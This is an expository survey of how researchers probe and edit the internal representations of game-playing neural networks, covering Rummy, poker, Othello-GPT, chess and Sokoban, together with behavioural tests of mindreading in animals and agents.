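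One candidate is minimum description length, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, recommends considering. It counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is higher when picking up a fact requires a complicated probe or a lot of training data. Linear probes also have a practical argument in their favor. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* notes that every component of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the internal state, so the network's next step can extract whatever a linear probe can.

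The two sides are measuring different things. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a simple probe can underestimate the total amount of information. But to learn what an agent has inferred from its observations, researchers need to know what form the information takes, and a very powerful probe hides that form.

### The Indian Rummy agent

Mohan's agent plays well, winning 53.9 per cent of its games against the strongest hand-written program. Mohan compared the probe's predictions with card counting, which gives the same probability to every card not in the agent's hand or on the discard pile.

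| Method | AUC | Top-13 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

Out of 13 cards, the probe found about 6.1 on average and card counting about 4.8. Mohan concludes that the network implicitly models the opponent's hand and identifies likely cards better than public information alone would allow. The second claim can't be literally true, because the network receives only public information and its own hand, and by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about the opponent's cards than those inputs do. The probe did better than card counting, which is only one way of using public information.

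Card counting, as Mohan describes it, leaves out important information about which cards the opponent has picked up. The agent's input consists of ten rows of 52 yes-or-no entries, one per card, and seven summary numbers. One row lists the opponent's discards, and another lists every card the opponent has taken from the discard pile. A card that the opponent took and hasn't discarded since must be in the opponent's hand, but card counting gives it no more weight than any other unseen card.

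A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A recall of 37.3 per cent is what card counting would achieve with about 35 possible cards, since 13/35 is 0.371. Suppose the opponent is holding three cards that it took from the pile in full view. Someone who simply noted these would have three certain hits and would choose ten more from the remaining 32 cards, of which the opponent holds ten. The expected recall is

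(3 + 10 × 10/32) / 13 = 0.471

The AUC for simple bookkeeping would be about 0.78, slightly higher than the probe's 0.744. The actual number of visible pickups will vary from turn to turn, but this bookkeeping could account for the probe's entire advantage over card counting.

The game software compiles the list of the opponent's pickups and gives it to the network at every decision, and the network has no recurrent memory. The probe result is therefore no evidence that the network remembers what the opponent did. Mohan first trained the network to imitate a program that tracks the opponent's draws and discards, so training also favored preserving the list's information inside the network.

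A raw-input baseline would help to settle what the probe found. This would be a linear probe trained and tested on the same games, but using the network's 527 input numbers instead of its 256 activations. It could give a positive weight to each pickup and a negative weight to each discard, and learn that an opponent who takes the 7 of hearts is more likely to have the 6 or the 8. If the baseline matched the probe's 47.2 per cent, there would be no reason to think that the network had inferred anything. If it did clearly worse, the network must have combined the inputs in a way that a weighted sum cannot, and probing an untrained copy of the network could show whether training was responsible.

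It would also help to score the probe only on cards whose location the agent can't know for certain, which excludes visible pickups. Success on those cards would require some inference from the opponent's behaviour, although a linear baseline might make that inference too. Mohan reports neither test, nor any intervention on the activations. The study shows that information about the opponent's hand reaches the last shared layer, but not that the network inferred it.

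### The poker transformer

Unlike the Rummy agent, the poker network of Kamel and colleagues learned to predict text records of simulated six-player Texas hold'em hands and was never trained to win. In this form of poker, each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. Kamel and colleagues probed the network for two facts, one certain and one uncertain.

The fact known with certainty was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified it with about 80 per cent accuracy and a nonlinear probe with about 98 per cent. Weak hands are far more common than strong ones, so Kamel and colleagues limited the number of examples of the common ranks. But hand rank follows directly from the player's own cards and the shared cards, all of which are in the text, so it is not hidden information.

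The gap between the two probes also leaves it unclear how much the network had computed. No weighted sum of separate card labels can determine whether two cards form a matching pair, but a nonlinear probe can make this comparison itself if the activations identify the individual cards. The linear probe's score of 80 per cent is better evidence that the network had already compared the cards, but Kamel and colleagues report no raw-input baseline or untrained network to measure it against.

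Equity is a player's chance of winning, given the cards still to come and the cards that others may hold. Kamel and colleagues estimated it by simulation and masked all private cards except one player's, because a probe could otherwise have read the opponents' cards from the text. A nonlinear probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the simulated values, explaining about 35 per cent of their variation.

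A player can estimate equity fairly well without inferring anything about the opponents, even though this looks more like a belief about hidden cards. Before any shared cards appear, a pair of aces beats a single random hand about 85 per cent of the time, while a 7 and a 2 of different suits win only about 35 per cent. A correlation of 0.59 is compatible with a network that learned how strong each starting hand is and ignored every bet, because such a network would still contain information about equity.

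The probe read equity best in the earliest layers, and its accuracy declined after about the fifth. This also suggests that equity was mostly a summary of visible cards, because an inference from several rounds of betting would more plausibly take several layers to build up, as the Stockfish evaluation did in AlphaZero. Kamel and colleagues suggest that accuracy declined because later layers compress the information to keep what is useful for predicting the next piece of text, which is also possible.

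Kamel and colleagues' own theory suggests a sharper test. They prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state. For example, a player might win 20 per cent of the time against an opponent's strong hand and 80 per cent against a weak one. If the opponent has the strong hand with probability *q* and the weak one otherwise, the player's equity, or chance of winning, is 0.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*). So if the network stored the belief state in a linearly readable form, a linear probe should be able to extract equity too. The reported result for equity comes from a nonlinear probe, so it doesn't confirm this prediction.

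A more direct test would compare hands in which the player's cards and the shared cards are identical but the opponents have bet differently. If the network infers hidden cards from betting, the probe's estimate should fall when an opponent who rarely bluffs makes a large bet. Kamel and colleagues also describe changing the activations along the directions found by a probe as part of their research programme, but they report no results. Their study does not show whether the network infers hidden cards or whether its predictions depend on the information that the probes found.

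### What a well-controlled probe establishes

Suppose a small probe trained on an agent's activations predicts an opponent's hidden cards much better than the same probe trained on the full history of observations, on an untrained network's activations, or with shuffled labels. The trained network must then have turned its observations into a form that makes the cards easier to predict. This would be good evidence that the agent has learned to infer the opponent's cards, although the probe might be detecting something that is only correlated with them. These controls don't test whether the agent's moves depend on the information.

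A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *SkyNet* (2026) found that a linear probe of a network for a game with face-down cards could not predict the total value of the opponent's hidden cards better than guessing the average. After extra training designed to encourage beliefs about hidden information, one version of the internal state gave an *r*² of 0.168. The original network may have lacked the information or held it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A low score can also be close to the best possible, because no player can predict a well-shuffled card with confidence. Where researchers can compute the correct belief state, comparing the probe with it would show whether a low score reflects poor inference or an unpredictable fact.

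The AlphaZero study states that its probes measure correlation, not causation, while a contemporaneous study of a similar network for the board game Hex also examined whether the network used the information. An agent can have information without playing better for it. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tested what players of gin rummy, a related card game, gain from seeing the opponent's hidden cards. A search program scored about 26 per cent against an expert program when it had to guess the cards and 85 per cent when it could see them. A learned player without memory gained nothing from seeing the same cards, even though a probe on its input would read the opponent's hand perfectly.

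## How can one show that an agent uses what a probe finds?

Probes can't show that an agent uses the information they find, so researchers test this with interventions. They change the agent's internal state partway through its computation and check whether the resulting move fits the altered information.

### Adding a direction

The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and moving the internal state along it raises the probe's score. The simplest edit is

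*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *h* is the original internal state, *v* is the direction and α sets the size of the push.

In a game of Generals.io, an agent might see the enemy base in the west before fog covers it again. A researcher can then take a probe that gives a high score when the base is in the east and add its direction vector to the agent's internal state. If the agent uses what the probe finds, it should now send its army east, even though its observations have not changed.

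A push of fixed size may do too little in one position and too much in another. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, instead make the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen target *T*:

*h*′ = *h* + *v* × max(0, *T* − *v*·*h*) / |*v*|²

If *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (3, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. To reach a target of 30, the edit adds 20/25 of *v*, which is (2.4, 3.2). The new state is (4.4, 4.2), and its score is 30. If the score had already been above 30, the edit would have changed nothing.

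### Swapping in activations from another game

Instead of constructing a new internal state, a researcher can borrow one. This is activation patching, one of several methods that *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes as replacing or perturbing internal states and measuring the change in behaviour. In the Generals.io example it would go like this:

1. Run the agent on game A, in which it saw the base in the west, and record its move.
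2. Run it on game B, which is identical except that it saw the base in the east, and save its activations.
3. Run game A again, but replace a chosen set of activations with the saved ones from game B.
4. Compare the two moves in game A.

If the chosen activations hold the location of the base and the agent uses that location, the army should go east in the second run of game A. Swapping these activations between two games in which the base is in the same place should not change where the army goes.

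This method doesn't require a probe, and the borrowed activations are ones that the network actually produces. But they also bring along everything else they encode about game B, so the two games have to match closely. A later section discusses research that used activation patching on the chess network Leela.

### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether the agent needs a component. The researcher sets the component's activations to zero, or to their average over many games, and measures how much worse the agent plays. If the component holds the location of the enemy base, ablating it should make the base harder for the agent to find without affecting how well it captures neighbouring cells.

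When an intervention makes an agent fail completely, the failure doesn't show what information the agent was missing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the previous section. At the start of each step, they replaced the main part of its recurrent memory with that part's average value, and the agent solved no levels.

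They also used a more selective method, in which they set a unit's value from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute the unit from the current observation. This erases what the unit had stored but still lets it respond to what the agent sees now, so the method directly tests whether the agent relies on stored information.

### What to compare an edit with

An edit to an agent's activations may change its move simply by disturbing the network. The basic control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. If random edits send the army east as often as the probe's "east" direction does, the experiment gives no evidence that the agent uses information about the enemy base's location.

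Another control checks that an edit leaves unrelated information and abilities intact. Editing the agent's information about the size of its own army shouldn't change its information about where the enemy base is, and editing the information about the base shouldn't impair the agent's ability to move its units.

Edits can also push the network into states that it never reaches in normal play and was not trained in. An edit may then fail because it breaks the computation, or succeed by triggering a response that plays no role in real games. Researchers can reduce this risk by using the smallest edit that works and checking that the agent still plays sensibly.

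It also matters how close the edit is to the output. Any network has activations that encode the move it is about to make, and changing them will change the move. An edit is more convincing if it changes a fact from which the network still has to compute its move.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods is on a network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc turns over any lines of enemy discs caught between it and another disc of its own colour. Every move must turn over at least one disc. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so you can't read the legal moves directly from a list of past moves.

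In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far, and was not told the rules or that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

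Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with at least 25.4 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent, so the network seemed to represent the board in a form that no weighted sum of its activations could recover.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network, which predicts moves for both players, represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the other player ("theirs"). Earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property.

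| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common content of each square at that point in the game | 61.8% |
| Linear, black or white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black or white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or theirs or empty | 99.6% |

To see why the wording matters, let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *c* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *c* is 1. No weighted sum of *m* and *c* can reproduce this product, just as no weighted sum could tell whether a Rummy opponent had picked up exactly one of two cards. A nonlinear probe can compute the product. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" reach 99.5 per cent accuracy.

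Li and colleagues next edited the network's representation of the board. They picked one square, gradually changed the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc there, and let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit in successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc from information that the edit hadn't changed. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results just by adding the "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction at every layer.

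Both studies scored the edits the same way. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn over a disc, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
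| Turn over a disc, linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible boards are the most impressive case because no training game could have led to them. The network can't have memorized their legal moves, so it must have computed them from the contents of the squares. These edits also meet Harding's third condition for a representation, that wrong information leads the agent to make corresponding errors, because the network predicted moves that were illegal on the real board but legal on the false one.

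Li and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant squares mattered. They edited each square in turn and measured how much the edit lowered the probability of the network's preferred move. Editing the squares that made the move legal had a large effect, while editing almost any other square had little.

Nanda and colleagues found some of the steps by which the network turns a list of moves into a board. In the first layer, attention heads, the transformer components that draw on earlier parts of the input, copy information about which squares have been played. Some heads use only the moves of the player about to move, others only the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move turned over, each as a direction in its activations. Subtracting the direction for one such disc made the network's predictions better fit a board on which that disc hadn't turned, reducing average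 errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

From about the middle of the game, however, the network often computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses simpler rules late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board still reduces average errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of the game, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns more generally that a mechanism researchers have confirmed by intervention may be only one of several that produce the same behaviour.

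The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

Othello-GPT therefore combines past moves into a representation of the current position and uses it. It doesn't have to remember those moves, because the full list is in its input at every step. The experiments also don't show whether it represents plans. The players in its training games moved at random, so there were no plans to infer, and "theirs" only records who owns a disc. Li and colleagues trained another version on championship games, whose players did have plans, but they probed it only for the board.

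### Editing a chess transformer

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar ran a similar experiment in chess, with more extensive controls, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026). They trained a 12-layer transformer on the move lists of 94 million online games. Its top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, and a linear probe identified the contents of 95 per cent of squares.

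The internal state seems to depend more on the position than on how the game got there. Davis and colleagues compared the states after different sequences of moves that led to the same board. These states were more alike than those of randomly chosen positions. On a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction, the difference grew from layer to layer, from 0.24 after the first to 0.70 after the last.

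For each edit, they subtracted the probe's direction for the piece the network was about to move, on its current square. They then measured how much probability the network gave to moves that would be legal if that piece were gone.

| Edit | Board used for judging | Probability given to legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | real board | 99.7% |
| None | board without the piece | 41.0% |
| Linear probe | board without the piece | 88.8% |
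| Sparse autoencoder | board without the piece | slightly above 41% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single clear meaning. In this experiment, the collection had 12,288 features, and about 14 were active at a time.

Davis and colleagues report success rates of 88 per cent for linear probes and 41 per cent for sparse autoencoders. But the network also scores 41 per cent with no edit, so the autoencoder edits had almost no effect. The unedited network scores this high because it gives only about 60 per cent of its probability, on average, to its most likely move. The rest mostly goes to moves of other pieces, which stay legal when the piece that would make that move is removed. Davis and colleagues think the autoencoder edits failed because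 an autoencoder learns features that are useful for reconstructing the internal state, and these need not correspond to pieces and squares.

The linear edit, a push along the probe's direction, changed the network's top choice in 99.95 per cent of cases. A random push of the same length changed it in only 1.25 per cent, so the edit's effect came from its direction and not merely from disturbing the network. However, pushes about ten times as strong made the network produce nonsense.

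Davis and colleagues also tried adding activations from about three turns later in the same game to the current ones. The network then gave 55 per cent of its probability to moves that were legal on the current board and 62 per cent to moves that were legal on the later one, so it fitted neither board well. Adding the later activations, rather than replacing the current ones with them, mixed two positions together. Activations from a real game can therefore still produce an abnormal internal state.

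### The Sokoban agent's plan

Othello-GPT and the chess transformer learned to predict moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studied an agent that learned to act for reward, and looked in its network for representations of its future moves rather than the current position. The agent plays Sokoban, where it can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Its network makes three passes, called ticks, through its three layers before each move. The network has no built-in program for simulating the game.

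The probes read the agent's own route and, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. The readings usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when one draws them as arrows on the board.

Probe readings taken after every tick showed the routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In some levels, the agent began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These are selected examples, but the study also tested the agent on 1,000 levels where it had to stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' readings predicted what the agent went on to do increasingly well.

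To test whether the agent follows these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent walks the route, and in others it pushes a box along it. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where it begins. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

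| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions were about as long as the probes' and worked surprisingly often, though their results varied greatly from one set to the next. Without this control, the 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer would look much stronger than it is. The results for the third layer are convincing for both kinds of route. In the study's examples, the edits also changed the probes' readings on squares the researchers hadn't edited, so that the arrows now followed the long route. The agent seems to have built a new plan around the edit.

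The plans also appear to explain why the agent benefits from time to think. Every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training, the researchers measured how well the probes could read the agent's plans and how many more levels it solved if it had to wait five steps before moving. The two measures rose together. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, since many abilities improve during training, but it fits with the finding that plans get better during the wait.

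These results all concern the agent's own plan. Sokoban has no opponent and no hidden information, and boxes move only when the agent pushes them. The results show that an agent trained only by reward can learn to look ahead, but not that it can predict what another player will do.

### How the network builds the plan

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of this kind of agent and tested it on hard standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe for boxes predicted over 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and the plan improves faster during them than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. The agent had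 apparently learned to walk around to get more time to compute.

They were less sure that the agent searches, meaning that it generates several plans, evaluates them and chooses the best. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the levels where extra time helped were not the ones that require a lot of work from a standard search program. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent improves a single plan by rules of thumb.

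In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels, which store future moves. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The connections between channels extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it, so an alternative can take over. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

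They tested several of these steps by altering the network. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the plan ran through the wall. When they cut the connections by which two routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. The agent therefore relies on a stored plan rather than working everything out again at each step.

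This is closer to search than the 2024 paper suggested, because the network compares alternative routes and discards bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues say the values in the path channels resemble estimates of how good a move is, but don't measure the length of a route. The agent tends to choose short routes only because these connect first.

### Why a failed edit doesn't prove disuse

The direction that best predicts a fact need not be the one the agent's policy uses. Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, both average 1 when the enemy base is in the east and −1 when it is in the west. Each has independent random noise, with a variance of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*. The agent goes east whenever *a* is positive and ignores *b*.

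Because *b* is more reliable, the best linear probe gives it four times as much weight as *a*, so the probe's direction is (1, 4). Pushing the state a distance of 3 in this direction from *a* = −1 and *b* = −1 raises *b* to 1.91, and the probe then classifies the base as being in the east with high confidence. But *a* rises by only 3/√17, or 0.73, to −0.27, so the army still goes west. A push of the same size along *a* alone would raise *a* to 2 and turn the army around.

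In Sokoban, too, the 2024 paper's probe predicted the agent's own route fairly well, scoring 72.3 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions could make the agent take an alternative move in only 20.7 per cent of cases. The 2025 paper edited the path channels for the agent's route directly, which worked in 53.2 per cent of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 53.2 per cent figure probably understates the path channels' influence, because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

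Edits to the channels that encode the agent's next move succeeded in up to 99.7 per cent of cases. This confirms what those channels do, but it is not evidence of planning, because any agent must encode its next move somewhere.

An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. In the chess transformer, linear probes were most accurate in layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Davis and colleagues suggest that very early edits fail because the network hasn't yet computed the board state, and late edits fail because the network has already used it.

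Other information in the network may also contradict the edit. The Sokoban edits in the 2024 paper changed only the square where the box or the agent currently stood, while the rest of the stored plan still followed the old route. The agent also often resisted edits that would have led it to push a box into a spot the box could never leave. In those cases, the agent may have registered the false information but not acted on it because doing so would have trapped the box.

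A failed edit along a probe's direction, like the one in the corridor game discussed in a later section, is therefore weak evidence that an agent ignores a fact. Swapping can provide stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on finding the right direction. If a researcher replaced the Generals.io agent's entire memory with its memory from a matching game in which the base was in the east, and the army still went west, the remembered location of the base could not have decided that move.

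## Which behavioural tests can tell a model from a learned habit?

In a behavioural test, a researcher puts an agent in a situation where an internal model and a learned habit would produce different moves, then checks which move it makes. This requires no access to the agent's network. Psychologists have run such tests on animals for decades and still disagree about whether any result could show that an animal takes account of what another animal sees or wants.

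### The logical problem

*What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) describes a well-known experiment in which chimpanzees compete for food. A dominant chimpanzee almost always takes food that both it and a subordinate can reach. When researchers put one piece where only the subordinate could see it, the subordinate got more food. It seems to have taken into account what its rival couldn't see.

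Sceptics led by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli object that a simpler explanation always fits equally well. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out the two explanations. The subordinate may reason that dominant animals take food they can see, and that this dominant animal can see the food. Or it may reason that dominant animals take food in their direct line of gaze, and that this food is in the line of gaze. The second explanation predicts the same behaviour without assuming that the subordinate reasons about what the dominant animal sees.

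Let *s* be the observable situation, *c* the rival's state of mind and *b* the rival's behaviour. A mindreader can't observe *c* directly, so it infers *c* from *s* and then predicts *b* from *c*. But an animal that knows that *s* leads to *c*, and that *c* leads to *b*, can also predict *b* directly from *s*. Every explanation by mindreading therefore has a matching one by behaviour reading. This is the logical problem, and the sceptics conclude from it that experiments of the current kind can't provide evidence of mindreading, even in principle.

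Both sides also appeal to simplicity. *Snipping or Editing?* describes the sceptical argument that behaviour reading is simpler because it removes one step from the causal chain. But an extra step can make the whole system simpler. With five cues that a rival can see the food and four possible responses, linking every cue directly to every response takes 5 × 4 = 20 links, whereas connecting them through a single internal variable for "my rival can see it" takes 5 + 4 = 9. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed such an "intervening variable" as the mark of mindreading, and *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls this the closest thing to a criterion both sides could accept.

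Halina replies to the sceptics that their problem affects all of science. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that if a theory uses unobservable things to connect one observation to another, it can always be rewritten to connect the observations directly. Scientists don't usually give up their theories for this reason. Halina accepts that no single experiment can rule out behaviour reading, but argues that a collection of experiments can provide evidence against it. Across these experiments, researchers keep the rival's state of mind the same and vary the cue. For example, a rival may fail to see food because its eyes are closed, its head is turned or a barrier is in the way. If chimpanzees treat all these situations alike, and the situations share no observable feature, the best explanation is that the chimpanzees group them by what the rival can see.

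The reply holds only if there is no common feature. The philosopher Robert Lurz suggests that "direct line of gaze" is one. Halina agrees that a shared cue would undermine the evidence, but says that experimenters have controlled for the likely candidates. One experiment involved no actual looking and tested whether chimpanzees allow for what a competitor could see. Halina also objects that sceptics propose their rules only after seeing the results, so the rules never predict anything new.

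The dispute should be easier to settle for artificial agents, because a researcher can log every game an agent has played, whereas nobody has a complete record of what a chimpanzee has seen other chimpanzees do. The researcher can use this log to list, before the test, the direct rules that training could have taught. The interventions described in the previous section also let the researcher look for the intervening variable directly.

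### The two-gate test

Suppose an agent guards a fort with two gates and earns a point if it is waiting at the gate the opponent tries next. The opponent picks up a tool in view of the agent. A crowbar fits the left gate and a key fits the right one. The opponent then disappears behind a wall, where there are more tools of both kinds, and the agent has to choose a gate.

At that moment the guard's observation must be identical whichever tool the opponent took. The observation can't include a record of past events, and both tools must take equally long to collect, or the turn number will reveal which one was taken. The guard also has to stay at its post until it chooses. Otherwise it could move left on seeing the crowbar, and a reactive policy could later pick the nearer gate, using the guard's position in place of memory.

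The researcher chooses the tool by tossing a coin in each of 200 trials. Since a reactive policy's choice can't depend on the tool, it will be right 50 per cent of the time on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. It has only about a 3 per cent chance of scoring 57 per cent or more. A guard that scores 90 per cent has almost certainly kept some trace of what it saw.

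That trace may record only that the opponent took the crowbar, or that the guard should go left, rather than the opponent's plan. A second condition, which the guard never met in training, distinguishes these stored cues from an inferred plan. The opponent takes the crowbar, tries the left gate, finds it sealed and goes behind the wall. From the guard's post, a sealed gate looks like any other. A guard acting on either stored cue still goes left, but one that has inferred the opponent's plan goes right, because the opponent still wants to get in and can now fetch a key.

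The guard can pass this test only if it knows what sealed gates do. It could have learned this by running into them during training, as long as it never saw an opponent do so. It then has to apply its own experience to an opponent. Researchers have tried the same idea on animals, and one study's title gives the result: *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*.

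A guard following a simple rule about gates could still pass both conditions. In a third condition, the guard sees the left gate being sealed while the opponent is behind the wall. The opponent doesn't know about the seal, so it will try the left gate first. The table shows where the guard would go under each explanation when the opponent has taken the crowbar.

| What guides the guard | Crowbar only | Opponent finds left gate sealed | Only the guard knows left gate is sealed |
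|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | same as with the key | same as with the key | same as with the key |
| Stored cue: "crowbar, so go left" | left | left | left |
| Gate rule: "follow the tool unless its gate is sealed" | left | right | right |
| Switching rule: "follow the tool, but avoid a gate the opponent has just tried" | left | right | left |
| Opponent's plan, given what the opponent knows | left | right | left |

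In the second condition, a guard that always follows the stored cue scores 0 per cent, while a reactive policy scores 50 per cent. A score near 0 per cent would be good evidence that the guard remembers the cue but does not infer the plan. A score near 50 per cent is harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar scene may have disrupted the guard's behaviour, or the guard may follow the cue in some trials and the plan in others.

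The researcher also has to switch off learning and clear the guard's memory between trials. Otherwise the guard could learn a new rule over the 200 trials, and only the first few would test what it inferred.

### Rules that still escape

The switching rule makes the same predictions as the plan in all three conditions. The guard could have learned this rule in training if opponents often tested one gate and then went to the other. To rule this out, the researcher could add a fourth condition in which the opponent opens the left gate, then goes back to fetch a companion. A guard that represents the opponent's plan would go left, while one that follows the switching rule would go right.

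A sceptic can always write a longer rule that covers the fourth condition too, but it explains the guard's behaviour only if training could have produced it. If no opponent in the training log met a sealed gate or went back for a companion, training never rewarded a rule specific to those cases. The guard must have extended something more general that it had learned, and the more new cases this handles correctly, the more it resembles a model of how opponents pursue goals.

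Halina's advice to vary the cues also applies here. In some games the opponent could reveal its target by its choice of tool, and in others by scouting one of the gates. A guard that treats these cues alike may still have stored only its own next move, "go left", and not the opponent's plan. The researcher can separate these two possibilities by varying the guard's task. If the guard must sometimes block the threatened gate and sometimes escape through the other one, the same opponent plan calls for opposite moves.

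Lurz proposes another kind of animal test that uses perceptual illusions, according to *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In the fort, the equivalent would be a left gate that works but looks sealed to the opponent. The guard would have to act on how the gate looks to the opponent, even though the guard has information that the gate works.

Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. In the 1990s, most comparative psychologists thought chimpanzees didn't understand seeing, partly because the animals often failed to distinguish between an experimenter who could see them and one who couldn't. Halina reports that those chimpanzees needed hundreds of training trials just to learn that they had to choose between two people. When later researchers presented one person at a time, chimpanzees proved more sensitive to whether that person could see them.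 Artificial agents can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested. An attack on Go programs, covered in a later section, shows how badly strong programs can play in unfamiliar positions.

### False beliefs in a grid world

The third condition of the two-gate test is a false-belief test. In the classic version, the Sally-Anne test, someone leaves an object in one place and it is moved while they are away. The subject has to say where that person will look for it. Children reliably pass from about the age of four, according to *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of social reasoning for AI agents.

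Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a version for neural networks. They first used reinforcement learning to train agents in a small grid world with four objects. Each agent preferred one object, but had to visit a certain square, the subgoal, before collecting it. The agents had recurrent memory and saw only the 5 × 5 squares around them. When an agent reached the subgoal, the four objects had a 10 per cent chance of instantly swapping places. If the agent couldn't see the swap, its next move didn't change, so it set off for where its object used to be.

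The researchers then trained a second network, ToMnet, to predict what such agents would do. Its input showed the entire grid, including swaps that the agent missed. They trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 new ones, giving it four earlier episodes of each new agent.

In the test, an agent saw its preferred object, walked away to the subgoal and then had to decide whether to go back. Swapping the objects within two squares of the agent made it much less likely to return, while a swap further away had no effect. ToMnet predicted this pattern, so its predictions allowed for agents having less information than it had.

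ToMnet's predictions were less exact in ordinary episodes. It tended to predict that distant swaps would affect agents slightly, as if their field of view had no sharp edge. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it estimated how far each one could see from its past behaviour. It also learned that an agent that missed a swap would correct its course later.

Rules about distance that don't involve beliefs could explain much of this. Whether an agent saw a swap depended only on how far away the objects were, so ToMnet could have learned that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move. It could also have learned how close a change must be to affect each kind of agent. By Halina's standard, the experiment would be stronger if agents could also miss a swap because they were facing away or a wall was blocking their view.

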